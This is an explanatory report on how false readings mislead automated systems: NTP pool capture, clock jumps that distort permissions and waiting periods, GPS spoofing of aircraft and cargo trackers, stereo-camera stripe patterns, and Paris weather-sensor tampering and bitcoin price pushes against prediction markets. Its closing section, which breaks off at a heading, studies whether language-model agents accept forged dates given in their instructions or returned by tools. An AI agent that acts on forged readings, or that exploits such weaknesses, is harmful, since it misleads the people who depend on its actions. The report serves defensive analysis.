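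Many routers, printers and other small devices instead use the NTP Pool, a worldwide group of volunteer-run servers. *Cleaning the NTP Pool* (2026) reports that an operator needs only an email address to register. In *On Borrowed Time*, Beverly and Rye (2026) found 6,242 active servers in the pool, but many shared a machine, an owner or a network, and only 1,227 (19.7 per cent) were fully independent. They calculate that one new server could attract half the pool's traffic in more than half of all countries, and that ten could do so in 90 per cent of countries.

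To check the calculation, Beverly and Rye added two servers to a small part of the pool, the six Hungarian servers that use the newer type of internet address. After about a day, their two servers made up 46.8 per cent of the addresses that the pool gave out there. This shows that a newcomer can capture traffic, but both servers always gave the correct time, so the test doesn't show that a newcomer can shift clocks. A program that compares several servers might still reject a false one. Computers are probably most exposed where a simple program relies on the pool. Konjerla and colleagues point out this combination in Debian, another version of Linux.

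Removing a bad server may not end the problem quickly. In a separate experiment, Beverly and Rye withdrew a server of their own from the pool, and it still received about 25 million requests a day over the following month.

On 19 November 2012, time servers at the US Naval Observatory accidentally gave the year as 2000 for 52 minutes, according to Microsoft (2012). Company networks whose main time servers had no protection against jumps in time were among the worst affected, and their clocks went back 12 years. *Behind the Random NTP Bizarreness of Incorrect Year Being Set* (Bambenek, 2012) traced the error to a server that had restarted with the wrong year.

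Small errors are harder to detect. In December 2025, an atomic clock failed at NIST's Gaithersburg campus, which put the time servers there off by about 10 milliseconds. Sherman (2025) told users in *Atomic time source failure at NIST Gaithersburg campus* that one server detected the step and stopped giving the time, but most continued because the error was too small to trigger their alarms. An error of 10 milliseconds makes no difference to a weekly deadline, but it could reverse the order of two trades.

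### Deadlines, expiry dates, waiting periods and speed scores

A false clock affects an objective differently depending on whether the objective refers to a date or to a length of time. Suppose an agent may issue refunds only from time s to time e, and its clock is wrong by d, so that it reads t + d when the real time is t. The agent acts when s ≤ t + d ≤ e, which means that the permission really runs

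from s − d to e − d

If the permission covers Friday to Sunday and the clock is two days fast, the agent starts issuing refunds on Wednesday and stops at the end of Friday. If the clock jumps ahead by a week on Friday morning, the permission seems to have expired before the agent has used it. A clock stuck on Saturday keeps the permission open indefinitely, and one set back by a year could revive a permission that ended last year. Deadlines shift in the same way, so an agent with a fast clock may abandon a task that it still had time to finish. (Many language-model agents receive the date as text, which someone can forge without touching the clock; a later section deals with that.)

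A waiting period depends on the difference between two readings. If the clock is wrong by d₁ at the start and by d₂ at the end, then

measured wait = real wait + (d₂ − d₁)

A clock error distorts a wait only if the error changes during the wait, because a constant error, however large, cancels out. Suppose an agent has to wait 48 hours before making a large payment, so that the account's owner has time to cancel it. If the clock jumps ahead by 48 hours after one minute, the agent pays at once, and correcting the clock afterwards won't bring the money back. A false time server couldn't affect a wait counted directly in the oscillator's cycles. But that count starts again whenever the machine restarts, so software often stores a date for long waits.

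Speed scores also depend on the difference between two clock readings. If the clock goes back 54 seconds during a 60-second task, the measured time is six seconds and the measured speed is ten times too high. An agent that is still learning then gets a false reward. A clock that always runs ten per cent slow does less harm, because it raises every measured speed by about 11 per cent and doesn't change their order. Even without tampering, a clock correction during a task can distort its score.

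A designer can't make all these rules safe by preferring a clock that errs in one direction. A clock that is ahead ends permissions early, which is usually the safer error, but it also shortens the waiting periods that give people time to object. Setting the clock back lengthens those periods, but it also extends permissions that should have ended.

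## How have vehicles been misled about where they are and what is around them?

A satellite receiver calculates its position and clock correction from the same signals, so interference with one often disturbs the other. Those who interfere usually seem to care about the position. *'It's quite a bit more than we expected'* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that Russia's official reason for disrupting satellite navigation along its western borders is protection from Ukrainian drones. The warring parties in the Middle East use jamming and spoofing to deflect drones and hide illegal ships. Airliners, merchant ships and even satellites that pass through these areas receive the same interference.

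### How many aircraft and ships does interference reach?

The most detailed public counts of interference come from aircraft broadcasts. Airliners carry a transponder that transmits their identity, position and speed to anyone in range, updating the position twice a second. This system, called ADS-B, has been compulsory in American and European airspace since the early 2020s. Hobbyists, academics and institutions pick up the broadcasts with more than 7,000 ground receivers and pool the data in the OpenSky Network. *Navigating Turbulence* (Felux, Lenders and colleagues, 2025) used this data to count interference worldwide throughout 2024.

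Felux and colleagues detect jamming from a number in each position message that indicates how far off the position could be. It is normally above 6 and often drops to 0 when the aircraft loses GPS. For every area and hour, they compare the flights that report a value below 4 with those that report one above 6. A spoofed receiver may still report a high value, because forged signals can look normal. To detect spoofing, they therefore look for impossible flight paths, with sudden jumps or unrealistic speeds or altitudes. They count a false location only if several aircraft report it.

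By this method, widespread spoofing of aircraft began in autumn 2023. It affected between 1,000 and 1,500 flights a day from about May 2024, and fewer than 500 a day from about September. Most of the drop was in the Middle East and the Black Sea. The Middle Eastern transmitter ran almost all day, every day during the summer, and then only intermittently.

Pultarova reports that in 2026, interference along Russia's western borders affects tens of thousands of flights a month. The 2024 peak works out at 30,000 to 45,000 flights a month, but the two figures can't show a trend because the 2024 count covers spoofing worldwide, while the 2026 figure covers a single region and includes jamming.

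Ships broadcast their positions through a similar system. RNTF's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026), a post by an American foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, links to a Georgia Tech study of 367,000 ships and 22 spoofing hot spots. The 367,000 figure counts all the ships studied, not just those with false positions. Ship data is also harder to interpret than aircraft data, because crews may falsify their own broadcasts to hide what they are doing. If dozens of ships suddenly appear to jump to the same spot, the likely cause is a nearby transmitter. If only one ship appears in an impossible place, it could be a victim of spoofing or a smuggler broadcasting a false position.

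Counts based on transponders miss interference because an OpenSky receiver picks up aircraft only within about 400 to 500 kilometres, and there are few receivers near the poles or the oceans. *Wide-Area GNSS Interference Monitoring with CYGNSS GNSS-R Delay-Doppler Noise Floor Observations* (2026) notes that ground networks in general are expensive and cover only the areas where someone has installed instruments. It proposes using satellites that already measure reflected navigation signals, because a jammer on the ground raises the background noise they record. The United States has no wide-area system for detecting GPS interference, according to RNTF.

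The rule that several aircraft must report the same false location removes random errors, but it would also exclude an attack on a single aircraft. The test for impossible flight paths might miss a forger who shifted a position slowly. The totals also depend on traffic, because if airlines route flights around a spoofer, the count falls even though the spoofer is still transmitting.

The counts also don't measure how many crews were misled. Most aircraft broadcast a position that comes from GPS alone, even if their navigation computers combine GPS with other instruments. This makes the broadcasts useful for finding spoofers, but an aircraft can broadcast a false position while its pilots see the right one. Felux and colleagues report that most passenger aircraft have detected spoofing and excluded GPS from their position calculation, and that large departures from the planned route have been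 very rare.

That is more reassuring than CANSO's guidance, cited in the first section, that current avionics do not detect spoofing automatically. The type of aircraft may explain part of the difference. Felux and colleagues exclude smaller, less well-equipped aircraft from their favourable verdict and mention a business jet that almost entered Iranian airspace without clearance. Todd Humphreys similarly writes in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Summary of Jamming and spoofing events in recent times* that business jets' backup units can accept the same false position as their GPS receivers (a later section covers such shared failures).

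Most of the recorded harm is less dramatic than a vehicle going off course. A terrain warning system that uses a false position can issue an instruction to climb when there is no mountain, and crews who have heard many false alarms may respond late to a real one. Some equipment also fails to recover after spoofing. Of 397 flights from Europe to America that had passed through spoofing over the Black Sea in summer 2024, 10 per cent were still reporting severely reduced navigation performance when they reached oceanic airspace. Interference can also disrupt flights without giving an aircraft a false position. In 2024 it made the GPS-based approach at the airport in Tartu, Estonia, unusable, and commercial flights stopped for weeks until the airport could offer an approach that used ground beacons.

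### Interference measured from orbit, and interference from orbit

Felux and colleagues trace warnings about weak, unauthenticated satellite signals back to at least the early 1990s. In June 2026, Pultarova reported that people now widely exploit this weakness. Pulsar-0, an experimental satellite owned by the Californian company Xona, carries a GPS receiver 500 kilometres above the ground. The signal it received was clean over North America but degraded to varying extents between France and the borders of Pakistan, falling from the usual 40 decibels to as little as 10 in the worst areas.

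A jammer adds noise without weakening the genuine signal, so these figures presumably give the signal's strength relative to the noise. A fall of 30 decibels means this ratio dropped to a thousandth of its earlier value.

Xona's measurements are evidence of jamming rather than spoofing, because the satellite lost its GPS position and did not receive a false one. Kaz Gunning, Xona's co-founder, said that a satellite in this situation may be unable to aim its camera at the right region or its antenna at the ground station.

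Xona has a commercial interest in the result because it plans to sell a rival navigation service with a signal 100 times stronger. Still, the affected regions include those where the aircraft data, which is independent of Xona, shows interference. Gunning acknowledges that the satellite's map is a poor guide to conditions on the ground, because a receiver at that height picks up jammers from a very wide area.

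Some interference also comes from space. Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys (2026), in *Chasing Lightning*, analysed data from 165 fixed reference stations that record satellite signals every second. On 75 days between January 2019 and early May 2026, stations spread over Europe, Greenland and Canada lost signal quality in the same second, and at least one of them lost five decibels or more. There were 17 such days in 2020, the most of any year, 12 in 2025 and 2 in the first four months of 2026, so the number has not grown steadily.

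No single transmitter on the ground or on an aircraft could have reached all these stations at once. To identify the source, Clements and colleagues compared when the interference reached different stations. This method reverses satellite navigation by using receivers at known positions to locate a transmitter. Four stations can locate such a source without other information, and two can narrow the search to a few candidates if the satellite is in a public catalogue. The measurements pointed to a small group of Russian early-warning satellites.

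Most events happened during office hours on working days, which suggests that people were switching something on. The timing doesn't show whether they meant to disturb GPS or did so as a side effect. Each event lasted less than ten seconds and made reception worse without creating a false position. The hourly aircraft statistics would probably miss such short events, so any one count may fall short of the total.

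### The stolen servers

The thefts of data centre equipment that NBC News reported in October 2026 include a clearer case of reliance on a false position. Thieves have taken more than $100 million worth of equipment from American trucks since June, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* gives the same total in its text, although the figure in its headline is "hundreds of millions". It adds that a single theft in Reno this year came to $38 million. These accounts all draw on NBC's reporting, so they don't corroborate one another.

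Wilkins describes two thefts in which someone rammed the vehicle escorting the load. The first load, $13 million of equipment, was bound for a data centre site in Georgia. Its trailer turned up in a lot a few days later without the equipment, and Wilkins does not mention a false position. The second load, a $10 million server rack bound for Texas, vanished, and in that case an unknown person also manipulated a GPS tracker. An Ars Technica article that RNTF reproduces in part says false tracking coordinates kept anyone from following the load remotely in "one of the largest thefts". This may be the Texas case, although $10 million is not especially large beside the theft in Reno.

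Whoever was monitoring the shipment relied on the tracker, and so had the wrong location for the load. The false location was presumably unremarkable, such as a point on the planned route, since a strange one would have raised the alarm. The thieves also removed the escort, perhaps because an escort could see the truck regardless of the tracker's signal.

The thieves may not have forged a satellite signal. The headlines mention GPS spoofing, but the Ars Technica article also describes thieves taking control of trucking companies' online accounts. Someone with that access might be able to change a position in the tracking software without transmitting a false signal. In that case, a receiver that could recognise forged satellite signals would not have helped.

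A tracker that keeps reporting correctly can help investigators a great deal. In June 2026, police in Illinois found a trailer carrying about $300,000 worth of copper wire, which they believe thieves took in Alabama. TechSpot reports that the tracker had kept transmitting from a truck yard in the Chicago area. Police recovered two trailers there, with equipment worth an estimated $1.3 million.

Cargo thieves can jam GPS trackers, and many evidently do. RNTF cites a 2020 Mexican government estimate that GPS interference devices of some kind were involved in 85 per cent of the country's cargo thefts, and knows of no comparable figure for the United States. A jammed tracker can set off an alarm when it goes silent, but if thieves feed it false coordinates, the monitoring system keeps receiving positions and has nothing to react to.

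None of these accounts involves an AI agent. An agent that supervised deliveries through the same tracker would receive the same false reading and would need another way to check it. Calling the driver would not be a reliable check, because in these thefts the goods ended up with drivers who were working with the thieves.

### One false position in a fleet of taxis

Fleet dispatch software relies on positions reported by many vehicles, so a false report from one vehicle can affect passengers elsewhere. Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in simulation in *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*. Their fleet served a 1,026-intersection part of San Francisco's road network, and ride requests followed patterns in real taxi data. The results are averages over 100 runs, each covering two simulated days.

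The simpler of the two planners they tested matches vehicles with passengers so as to keep the total cost low. For one vehicle and one passenger,

cost = time from the vehicle's reported position to the passenger + time from there to the destination

The ride takes the same time whichever vehicle comes, so the planner's choice depends on the positions the vehicles report. Suppose the ride takes eight minutes and a taxi that reports its true position is three minutes away, for a total of 11 minutes. A second taxi is 12 minutes away, for a total of 20, but it falsely reports that it is next to the passenger, so its total appears to be eight. The planner sends the second taxi, which never comes. The passenger then either gives up or waits until the planner reassigns the request.

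Francos and colleagues assume a strong adversary. The dishonest vehicles know how the planner works, which passengers are waiting and where the honest vehicles are, and they coordinate their reports. They also keep each false position within a set distance of the true one so it is harder to detect. But they can't invent extra vehicles, and they never serve the passengers they attract.

The study measures performance at each moment as

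loss = passengers now waiting + passengers who have given up so far

A single dishonest vehicle among 35 honest ones made the system unstable, meaning the average loss kept growing for as long as the simulation ran. Limiting how far the false positions could stray from the true ones did not prevent lasting damage.

"Unstable" may sound worse than it is, because it covers a low, steady rate of failures as well as a collapse. Passengers who give up are never removed from the total, so even one cancellation an hour would make the average grow without limit. Francos and colleagues show the loss as rising curves and don't give a single percentage. Thirty-five vehicles was also the smallest honest fleet that could keep up with demand, so there were no spare vehicles to absorb the wasted journeys.

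Their defence checks each vehicle's reported position against an independent reference and tracks its record with passengers. A vehicle gains credit for completing a pickup and loses credit when a passenger it should have collected gives up or has to go with another vehicle. Enough bad evidence of either kind removes the vehicle permanently. Until then, the planner gives its reports full weight rather than discounting them as bad evidence builds up.

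Position checks caught large falsehoods fairly early, but became less informative as the false positions got closer to the true ones. The service record took longer, but worked however small the falsehood was. Using both kinds of evidence together produced the lowest losses, left the fewest dishonest vehicles in service, and rarely removed an honest one.

Detecting and removing the dishonest vehicles brought only a partial recovery. The queue of waiting passengers shrank, but passengers who had already given up still counted toward the loss. How much the fleet recovered depended on the planner and on spare capacity. The study's more sophisticated planner simulates the next several minutes before it chooses an action. While dishonest vehicles remained in the fleet, this could make matters worse, because it simulated those vehicles as if they would do their jobs. With a 10-minute horizon, the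 system could stay unstable even after their removal, but with a 20-minute horizon it settled down. With 49 honest vehicles, one dishonest vehicle and a 30-minute horizon, the sophisticated planner did better than the simple one.

These results have limited application to a real fleet because the position check in the simulation can use each vehicle's true position. A real dispatcher would need a second source of positions that the adversary couldn't also falsify. Francos and colleagues did set the check's thresholds using real GPS readings from ground vehicles. They also examined about 158,000 GPS readings from a drone, some of them spoofed, and again found that stealthier attacks looked more like normal operation.

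The other assumption is that a dishonest vehicle never does honest work. Each vehicle's service score starts at one half, and a poor service record alone gets a vehicle removed only when its score falls to one tenth. With the study's settings, that takes 32 penalties for a vehicle that has completed no pickups, plus nine more for each pickup it completes. The score of a vehicle that mixed enough real work with its false reports would never fall that far. Francos and colleagues leave such partly compliant adversaries for future study.

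The simulation shows how damage from one false reading spreads to passengers who have no connection with the vehicle that sent it, but it can't tell us how often drivers or hackers would attempt this, or how long a human dispatcher would take to notice that a taxi hasn't arrived.

### Stripes that change the apparent distance

A vehicle that knows its own position can still be wrong about what is in front of it. Many vehicles and robots judge distance with a stereo camera, which is two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object appears at noticeably different places in the two images, while a distant one hardly shifts. The software finds the same point in both images, measures the shift and calculates

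distance = focal length × gap between the cameras ÷ shift

This works only if the software has matched the right points. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are half a metre apart, a car 20 metres ahead produces a shift of 25 pixels. But if the back of the car has identical stripes that repeat every five pixels, the software may match a stripe with the one next to it. It would then measure a shift of either 30 pixels, which puts the car about 17 metres away, or 20 pixels, which puts it 25 metres away.

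*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system placed part of that vehicle closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking, and braking hard without cause could endanger the traffic behind. The researchers, led by Sara Rampazzi at the University of Florida and working with two Japanese universities, found the same weakness in every type of system they tested, including several sensors, conventional matching algorithms and AI models that estimate depth. A small pattern in the right place could be enough to change the estimate.

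The researchers used simulations as well as a real vehicle and real sensors at the university's test site. The physical test is better evidence than a simulation that the effect occurs with real lenses and lighting. But the university's announcement gives no success rates, distances or speeds, so it shows that the error can happen, not how often it would happen on a road. The announcement also doesn't report anyone using the technique outside the research.

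Rampazzi points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can produce the same error without an attacker. The problem differs from a forged satellite signal because both cameras accurately record the light that reaches them, and the mistake arises when software compares the images. Proof that the images came unaltered from the vehicle's own cameras would therefore not help. A second stereo camera of the same kind might repeat the mistake, since the weakness appeared across different sensors and algorithms.

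Lidar might catch this error because it measures distance by timing a laser pulse to an object and back, not by matching stripes. But it depends on arrival times, as a satellite receiver does, so a stray pulse or one sent by an attacker can look like a nearby object if it arrives too early. Francos and colleagues cite several studies of attacks on vehicles that use lidar to find their position, and others on vehicles that share what their sensors detect. When vehicles share this data, a false message from one car could make another brake for an obstacle that isn't there.

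The Florida team also changed the software. They gave the conventional algorithms an extra step that recognises a repeating pattern and stops the system from choosing the wrong match. They also changed how the AI models respond to such patterns, aiming to remove the cause of the error rather than only train the models on more examples of stripes.

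## What happens when a payout depends on one reading?

Prediction markets let people bet on future events by trading contracts, which typically pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Each contract follows a fixed rule that names a source and pays according to what that source reports. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) describes how Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, uses software on a public blockchain to create the contracts and pay the winners. The software can't measure the weather or the price of bitcoin, so it needs the result from outside. For prices, the result usually comes from a *data oracle*, a service that delivers outside facts to automated contracts.

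No AI agent is known to have been a victim in either of the two cases below, though trading programs may have been among the losers, since the blockchain records accounts (called wallets) but not who or what controls them. The contract's rule is still a condition on acting, like the airport gate that opens only at certain hours. An agent told to pay an insurance claim whenever a certain weather station reports more than 20°C would depend on the station's reading in the same way. The main difference is that a prediction market publishes the rule, the source, the deadline and the odds, so anyone can work out what a false reading would be worth.

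### Two warm evenings in Paris

The temperature reading at Charles de Gaulle airport averaged 18°C on the afternoon of 6 April 2026, then jumped to 22°C at about 7 pm and dropped back. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that a Polymarket user won $14,000 by betting on 22°C.

The temperature reading jumped again on 15 April. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was already falling when the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Each jump produced the station's highest reading of the day, the figure that decided Polymarket's contracts on the daily high in Paris.

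On the second day, one trader made $21,398 from a $119 stake, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The trader paid about half a cent for each dollar of the payout, a price that implied the outcome was nearly impossible. The stake was 20 times the trader's usual bet, and the trader later deleted the account.

There is good evidence that the reading was wrong. Bubblemaps, a French analytics firm, found that no other station in the area recorded the jump. The humidity reading also fell abruptly at about that time. Warming air by five degrees without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, so the fall suggests that something heated the air around the instruments and that the thermometer was working.

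The evidence about who was responsible is much weaker. Technicians from Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station, and the service then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. The April reports identify no suspect or confirmed cause, and the methods proposed on online forums are guesses. The winning bets look suspicious, but they don't show that either winner touched the sensor or knew who had. The betting volume is even weaker evidence. The two contracts attracted about $1.4 million, and each drew more than double the usual amount for Paris that month, but some of that money may have arrived after traders noticed the odd readings.

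In July, France ordered internet providers to block Polymarket completely. *En bloquant Polymarket, les autorités françaises censurent une source d'information* (Lellouche, 2026) presents the order as a measure against illegal betting. The company was contesting the ban by August, according to Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026), but neither the order nor the challenge is evidence about the sensor.

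The contract was easy to manipulate because it used the highest reading of the day. Correct readings later in the day do not lower a false maximum. If the contract had used a 24-hour average instead, a five-degree error lasting half an hour would have raised it by only about a tenth of a degree. On 19 April, Polymarket's Paris contracts switched to data from another airport, Le Bourget. They no longer relied on the suspect sensor, but each still depended on the highest reading at one place.

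The station's readings also had more important uses than betting. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the anomaly to Météo-France, spotted it because his company certifies insurance policies that pay out when the weather at the airport meets set conditions. He told Insurance Journal that pilots and controllers rely on the station's data for take-offs, landings and choosing a runway. None of the reports mentions any effect on a flight, but someone may have put false data into a safety system for a $21,000 bet.

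### How moving a price can pay

Polymarket offers contracts on bitcoin's price over five-minute periods. An "up" contract pays $1 if the price at the end is at or above the price at the start, and a "down" contract pays if it is lower. In half of these periods, the price on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, ended less than 0.07 per cent from where it had started. Suppose bitcoin starts at $80,000 and stands at $79,990 shortly before the end. A trader who holds enough "up" contracts could gain by buying bitcoin until the price passes $80,000, even if that bitcoin then loses a little value.

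Dai and colleagues model this with one market for bitcoin and another for the contract. A manipulator buys a contract, sees an ordinary bitcoin trade, and then decides whether to buy bitcoin just before settlement. She does so if

rise in the chance of winning × $1 > cost of the push

Pushing the price up costs her whatever she overpays for the bitcoin. She has no reason to do it if the ordinary trade was a purchase, since that has already raised the price, but if it was a sale, a push may still win her the bet. Dealers who expect pushes treat late purchases as uninformative and raise their prices less in response, which partly limits the tactic.

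The dealers' caution makes ordinary bettors lose money on average, even if they never trade with a manipulator. After an early sale, a genuine late purchase would normally bring the price back to its starting level, but the dealers' weaker response leaves it slightly below. In the study's worked example, a bettor pays 50 cents for an "up" contract that has only a 47 per cent chance of paying $1, an average loss of 3 cents.

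The earlier research that Dai and colleagues review mostly concluded that manipulation does little lasting harm to prediction markets, because other traders correct the odds. But distorting the odds on an election doesn't change who wins, whereas buying bitcoin changes the price that decides the contract.

### Trading in the last ten seconds

The five-minute contract launched on 12 February 2026, and Dai and colleagues studied 16,073 of these contracts up to 8 April. They compared bitcoin trading on Binance in those weeks with trading in July to early October 2025, before Polymarket offered any contract of this type. They measured the net flow of orders, the gap between buying and selling, in ten-second steps. After the launch, the net flow in the last ten seconds, relative to the rest of the five minutes, was 50 per cent higher than before.

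The increase was largest in the contracts where a push was most likely to change the payout. In about 6 per cent of contracts, the odds were still close to even ten seconds before the end, and the late jump in order flow was 3.9 times as large in these as in the others. Within ten seconds after settlement, about a quarter of the final price move had reversed in the near-even contracts and about a tenth in the rest. The earlier period showed no such reversal. New information about bitcoin should change its price permanently, so a reversal suggests that some of the trading had another purpose. But most of the movement did not reverse, so it probably included genuine price changes as well as pushes.

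Dai and colleagues labelled 1,613 contracts as manipulated because their final bursts of trading, relative to each contract's normal level, were in the largest tenth. Some of these contracts had a favourite with odds of at least 90 per cent ten seconds before the end. When the burst went against the favourite, the favourite lost 34 per cent of the time, whereas such upsets happened in only 1 per cent of the contracts without the label. This comparison can't establish intent, because a large late trade can move the price and change the winner whatever its motive.

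The main innocent explanation is hedging. A dealer who has sold many "up" contracts might buy bitcoin to cover the risk of paying out. Dai and colleagues reply that a nearly decided contract leaves almost nothing to hedge, yet late bursts of trading overturned a third of these contracts. The dealers' exposure also built up throughout the five minutes, while the bitcoin purchases came at the very end. Hedging therefore probably doesn't explain most of the pattern.

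The "manipulated" label is still broad. It covers a tenth of the contracts by definition, and 6.2 per cent of contracts passed the same threshold in a later period, when pushes had apparently stopped working. Many of the 1,613 probably contained only a burst of ordinary trading.

### $8.2 million or $1.28 million?

Press reports give two very different figures for the gains. One, $8.2 million, is the combined net profit, before fees, that 821 wallets made on Polymarket in the 1,613 contracts labelled as manipulated. In the same contracts, the dealers who continuously quote prices lost about $0.6 million and everyone else lost $7.6 million.

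CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes the $1.28 million as the net transfer from ordinary traders and the $8.2 million as gross gains. SMU, the Singapore university where Yu works, also gives the $1.28 million figure. That figure does not appear in the paper's main text, and CryptoNexa's explanation doesn't fit the paper's numbers, because the $8.2 million is already net of losing bets and ordinary traders' net loss is $7.6 million. The $1.28 million may come from an earlier version of the study.

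The larger figure is uncertain too. The 821 wallets are those that traded in at least five of the manipulated contracts and made at least $2,000 from them. Out of some 243,000 wallets, some would pass that test by luck, and once the winners are counted separately, the remaining traders are bound to show a loss. Dai and colleagues point out that the 821 wallets only broke even in other contracts, but lucky winners would tend to do the same. Stricter or looser thresholds give totals between $4.1 million and $10 million.

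The $8.2 million also leaves out what the pushes cost on Binance, which doesn't publish trades by account. The final bursts each involved roughly $1.7 million of bitcoin. A 0.1% loss on buying and reselling that much would be $1,700, a third of the average gain of $5,096 per contract. The manipulators' real profit was therefore probably lower than their Polymarket winnings, though nobody outside Binance can say by how much.

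### A false reading and a moved price

In Paris, the reading was apparently false, because the air over the airport did not warm to 22°C even if the air around the sensor did. The reading in the bitcoin contracts was accurate, because people were trading bitcoin at about the price the oracle reported, but some of them had apparently pushed the price to that level.

Checking a second exchange would not expose a push on the price, although a second thermometer could expose the error in Paris. Polymarket's oracle, Chainlink, already combined prices from many exchanges, using averages and medians. But some traders profit from price differences between exchanges, and their trades keep the prices within a few hundredths of a per cent of each other. A push on the largest exchange therefore soon moves prices on the others, and all the sources correctly report the new price.

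Combining prices from several exchanges made pushes less reliable. Binance's price and the oracle's differed slightly, and in about 15 per cent of contracts they ended on opposite sides of the line between winning and losing, so a push that only just crossed the line on Binance could fail.

Whether a reading is false also depends on how the designer defines the target quantity. The Paris reading was false if the contract was about the temperature in Paris. If the contract was about the temperature at the sensor, the reading may have been correct, and someone changed the quantity itself, as the bitcoin traders did. The bettors surely cared about the weather, not the air in one instrument shelter. A designer who tells an agent to act on "the temperature reported by this station" likewise substitutes a local measurement for the weather, perhaps without noticing.

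For some contracts, changing the actual outcome would do far more damage than the lost bets. Boursorama mentions the fear that betting could tempt people to start fires, and *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports similar concerns about contracts on drug trials and flight cancellations. Better sensors would not help here, because the fire or cancellation would be real.

### Longer contracts and averaged prices

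Polymarket had offered a fifteen-minute bitcoin contract with the same oracle since October 2025. Manipulators mostly left it alone, and a lack of money at stake can't explain why, because it was the most heavily traded contract of its type until the five-minute version arrived. Dai and colleagues estimate that the fifteen-minute contract raised net order flow in the last ten seconds by 7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the five-minute contract, and they found no reversal they could attribute to it.

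Their explanation is that a longer period usually carries the price too far from its starting point for one push to change the winner. In the model, each purchase moves the price up a step and each sale moves it down a step. With an even number of trades, n, a push pays only if purchases and sales are exactly equal. The chance of that is

C(n, n/2) × ((1 − π²) ÷ 4)^(n/2)

Here π is the probability that a trade comes from someone who knows bitcoin's true value, and C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to arrange equal numbers of purchases and sales. If π is 0.3, the chance of equal numbers is 46 per cent with two trades, 15 per cent with ten and about 1 per cent with fifty. The manipulator can still push the price after fifty trades, but she rarely has a reason to.

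This probably explains only part of the difference between the two contracts. Over a few minutes, bitcoin's price moves roughly like a random walk, so its typical distance from the starting price grows with the square root of time. A contract three times as long should therefore end in a near tie only about 40 per cent less often, which seems too little to explain a fall from 50 per cent to 7 per cent.

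Timing may also have played a part, because the fifteen-minute result comes from the months before February 2026, when fewer traders may have known the tactic. Every third five-minute contract ends at the same moment as a fifteen-minute one. After the launch, the late jump in trading at these shared endings was about three times as large when only the fifteen-minute contract was near even as when neither contract was. So making a contract last fifteen minutes seems to weaken the incentive to push but not remove it.

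Longer contracts have drawbacks for users, although Dai and colleagues do not quantify them. They tie up a bettor's money for three times as long, so the bettor can place only a third as many bets in succession. They also work less well for anyone who wants protection against a price move in the next five minutes. For people who bet for fun, the main drawback is a longer wait, which seems worth accepting for fairer odds.

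Averaging the price avoids the longer wait. On 7 August 2026, Polymarket stopped using the price at a single moment. Since 14 August, its five-minute contracts have compared the average price over the 60 seconds before the start with the average over the last 60 seconds. Pushing the price during the last ten seconds now changes the final figure by a sixth as much as before.

Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the switch with 79 days under the 60-second rule. Before the switch, a burst of trading against a favourite with odds of at least 90 per cent overturned the result 27 per cent of the time. Afterwards, it did so 2.5 per cent of the time, hardly more than the 2.0 per cent in contracts without a burst. There was still some extra trading in the last ten seconds, but the price no longer moved unusually far during that time. They found little sign that manipulators had adapted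 by spreading their trades over the whole minute.

The manipulators' profits also fell. As a group, the 921 wallets that met the study's test for manipulators before the switch had earned $3,168 per manipulated contract, and afterwards they earned $6. This drop is weaker evidence than the fall in overturned results, which doesn't depend on picking out winners. A group chosen for its past winnings will usually do worse later even if the rules stay the same.

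Averaging also has drawbacks. Traders know much of the result early, because five sixths of the final average is already fixed ten seconds before the end. The contract also no longer pays on the price at the closing moment, which matters to anyone who wanted to insure against that price.

### Who supplies the readings now?

Kalshi, a federally regulated American rival of Polymarket, has also changed its weather data. Since 14 August 2026, its contract on New York's highest temperature has used figures from The Weather Company instead of the National Weather Service, according to Gil. The two companies present this as a partnership, not as a response to tampering. The Weather Company may earn a fee when its readers open Kalshi accounts, so it now has a financial interest in the betting, though not in any particular result. Gil describes weather markets as far less vulnerable to insider trading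 than other markets. The Paris case suggests that an outsider with access to an instrument is a more serious threat to them.

Exchanges have extended short-term price contracts beyond cryptocurrency, and the contracts' protection against manipulation varies. Nasdaq's contracts, which the US securities regulator approved in April 2026, settle on the price from the exchange's closing auction, where many participants' orders together set a single price. CME Group's hourly contracts settle on an average over the last 30 or 60 seconds. Kalshi has listed fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver since August, which are closer in length to the bitcoin contracts that traders apparently manipulated.

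## Do language-model agents check the readings their tools return?

A blockchain contract set to pay out at 22°C will do so however strange the reading looks. A language-model agent applying the same rule could in principle notice that a five-degree jump at dusk is odd and look for a second thermometer. Several experiments from 2026 test whether agents do this.

A language model usually receives its readings as text through the *harness*, the software that runs the model's tool calls and passes back the results. The date may appear in the agent's instructions, a file it opens or a tool's output. A price or a location usually comes from a tool.

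Agents seem to look up the date mainly when they haven't been given it. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested five models on requests from a user who returns to a conversation after a break. Four of the models called a clock tool in 157 of 168 responses when the request didn't include the current date, but in only 30 of 168 when it did. The fifth model hardly ever called the clock. The dates in the requests were correct, so skipping the clock did no harm, but an agent that skips it whenever a date is supplied would probably also accept a false date in its instructions.

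### A forged date in a file, a forged time from a tool

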